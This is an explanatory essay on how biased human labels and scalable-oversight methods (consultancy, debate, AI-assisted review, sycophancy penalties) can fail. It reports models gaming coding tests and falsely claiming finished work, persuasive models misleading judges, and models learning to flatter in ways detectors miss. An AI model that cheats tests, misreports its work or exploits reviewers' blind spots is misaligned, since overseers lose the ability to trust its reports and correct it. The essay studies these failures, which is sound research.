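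Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half of them obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors that reviewers catch, 5 obvious and 35 subtle errors remain. The model is now more accurate, but reviewers would catch only 37.5% of its remaining errors, down from 60% of the original ones.

Training could also reward a model for making its errors harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues cite examples of behaviour that reviewers might mistake for success. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures are evidence that models sometimes misreport their work, but not that human approval taught them to do it, since automatic tests can reward cheating too.

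Experiments on persuasion give more direct evidence that a convincing model can make people's judgments worse. In a format called consultancy, researchers assign a model an answer to argue for, which is right half the time, and a judge decides whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result. If those verdicts were training labels, their error rate would depend on how capable the judged model was, so an error rate measured on last year's model would be out of date.

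### What the labels cannot settle

In the egg example, the labels show only that the longer answer leads by 0.5. That could be a true value of −0.5 plus a bias of 1.0, a true value of 0.5 with no bias, or any other two numbers that add up to 0.5. Comparing pairs with different lengths doesn't separate value from bias. If each extra hundred words raises an answer's log-odds by 0.3, people may value the words or be too easily impressed by them. Some people do want more detail, and Zhang and colleagues found length to be the most common source of disagreement between annotators.

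In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias the person has. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

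Three explanations fit anything a person does. The person may want exactly what their actions achieve and pursue it perfectly. They may want the exact opposite and always choose the worst way to get it. Or they may want nothing and act out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't rule out these absurd ones, because they are among the simplest. A realistic account of human biases takes longer to write down, and it has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the person wants the reverse of everything. Without further assumptions, an observer could act on the wrong reward function and do very badly by the person's real standards.

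Preference training assumes that people choose better answers more often than worse ones. This rules out the most absurd explanations of their choices, such as that they want the opposite of everything they choose, but it does not rule out a shared preference for padded answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues showing that an observer who assumes mistakes are random draws the wrong conclusion when people repeat the same mistake.

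The missing information has to come from normative assumptions about which parts of people's behaviour count as mistakes. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. A developer could assume that repeating the same content adds no value, that people judge better when they have more time, or that passing a set of tests makes a program correct. Each of these could distinguish the bias from the preference in some cases. But none of them can be inferred from the labels, and if annotators have authority in Coyne's sense, so that they decide what counts as a good answer, their preference for longer answers isn't an error.

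### Measuring and removing a named bias

If the developer assumes that padding adds nothing, they can measure the length bias by adding repetitive text to an answer and asking annotators to compare the two versions. With the bias in the egg example, 73% would choose the padded version, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.0. Subtracting 1.0 from the observed lead of 0.5 gives a true lead of −0.5. About 500 of these comparisons would measure the bias to within 0.2 either way.

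The correction then works only if padding has the same effect in ordinary pairs. Suppose annotators notice repetition less readily than real detail, and the bias on ordinary pairs of the same lengths is only 0.4. An observed lead of 0.5 then contains a true lead of 0.1, but subtracting 1.0 from the observed lead would give a deficit of 0.5. Questions with known answers have the same limitation. They show how often a fluent false answer wins when somebody already knows the truth, and annotators may be more or less gullible on other questions.

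Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for sycophancy. They subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They choose the smallest penalty that keeps the model from agreeing more often than it did before preference training, and prove that, of all models that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary preference training would produce. The method prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. In the example where agreement scored 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5, and the model still agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time.

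Applying the penalty requires a program that detects agreement and a way of knowing that the user is wrong. Agreement can be hard to detect when a model only selects the facts that suit the user, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite a 2024 paper by Papadatos and Freedman, which found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

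These methods work only for a bias that somebody has thought of. If annotators also like bullet points, a penalty on length leaves that bias in place. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic distillation has a similar limit, because their reward models differed in how they scored length only after the researchers had designed them to.

### Better judgments and checkable results

When nobody knows what the bias is, a developer can collect some labels from people who are less likely to have it. A small number of these labels can be enough. A majority of 25 careful readers would prefer the shorter egg answer about 90% of the time, whereas a majority of 10,000 skimmers would essentially never prefer it.

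It is hard to know which annotators are careful. A difference between fast and slow judgments shows that time matters, but not that the slow ones are better. Experts may share a bias from their training, and they are expensive, so they can check only a sample. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether giving annotators more time helps or hurts overall, since it yields fewer labels. It also proposes studying whether annotators should discuss a pair before rating it, and whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings. Discussion could correct a mistake or spread it, and weighting by confidence would backfire if annotators who skim felt surer than those who read carefully.

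For some tasks, developers can check answers without relying on human opinion, for example by running a program's tests or having a computer check a formal proof. The result can contradict every annotator at once, which no method based on their agreement can do. But these checks can measure the wrong thing, as the models that cheated on coding tests show. Answer keys and automatic checkers also have errors, as the physics benchmarks showed.

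Bowkis and colleagues point out that many judgments have no such check, including judgments about whether a safety test on one model is evidence about the next. In most sciences, a mistaken judgment eventually leads to a failed prediction, and researchers then correct the judgment. That process is less reassuring when the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use.

### Help from an AI system

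An AI assistant could help annotators find mistakes they would otherwise miss, but it could also give them all the same wrong idea. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple forms of help and found no overall advantage for either. The participants knew that the model they were judging was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

The preprint *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers. They could talk freely with a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of these questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

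In the main experiment, participants read a long answer from the model and researched its claims online. One group also received the model's guidance on checking its answer. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. More time and a search engine therefore don't guarantee an independent check, because people may use them to look for reasons to believe what they have already read.

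Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They attribute this to people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. Suppose people know the answer to 30% of questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. Together they are right 82.5% of the time, even though nobody has caught a model error on a question they couldn't answer themselves.

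These labels would be seriously flawed as training data because all the wrong ones, 17.5% of the total, match a mistake the model made. The labels would still look reliable by most measures, since people would agree with each other and with the model. In the 2022 data on factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. That fits the explanation, though people may also have talked longer about harder questions.

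Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. The model they used was also weak by today's standards. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but people would know fewer things that it didn't, so they would be even more tempted to defer to it and would find it harder to check.

### Debate that allows for wrong answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a method that doesn't require knowing what the bias is. It builds on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and break it down into smaller questions that people can answer. Irving assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of these smaller questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Unlike the errors described by rDPO's flip rate, these errors don't have to be random, so they can all concern the same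 subject and point the same way.

One system, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any other. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on people being right about any particular small set of questions. In Irving's idealised version, where both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

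The share of questions that people get wrong depends on which questions are counted, and Irving sees a problem in choosing them. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally face, but a debate between two clever systems might consist almost entirely of strange questions from that 1%. The developer can observe which questions arise in debates and count those instead, but would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about them.

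In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry, that Bob might have too much power. If ε is 1% and there are a million possible questions, Bob can mark 10,000 of them, which could include every question relevant to the topic. Dai's example is a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The answers relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could rewrite all the relevant ones and defeat Alice even when she is right. The method would then be safe but of little use for specialised questions, where people most need help.

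Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that teams of experts could sometimes spend much longer on a sample of questions to get a rough estimate of the error rate. Otherwise, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this second method "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much doubt the system can tolerate and still be useful, which may be less than the share of questions that people get wrong.
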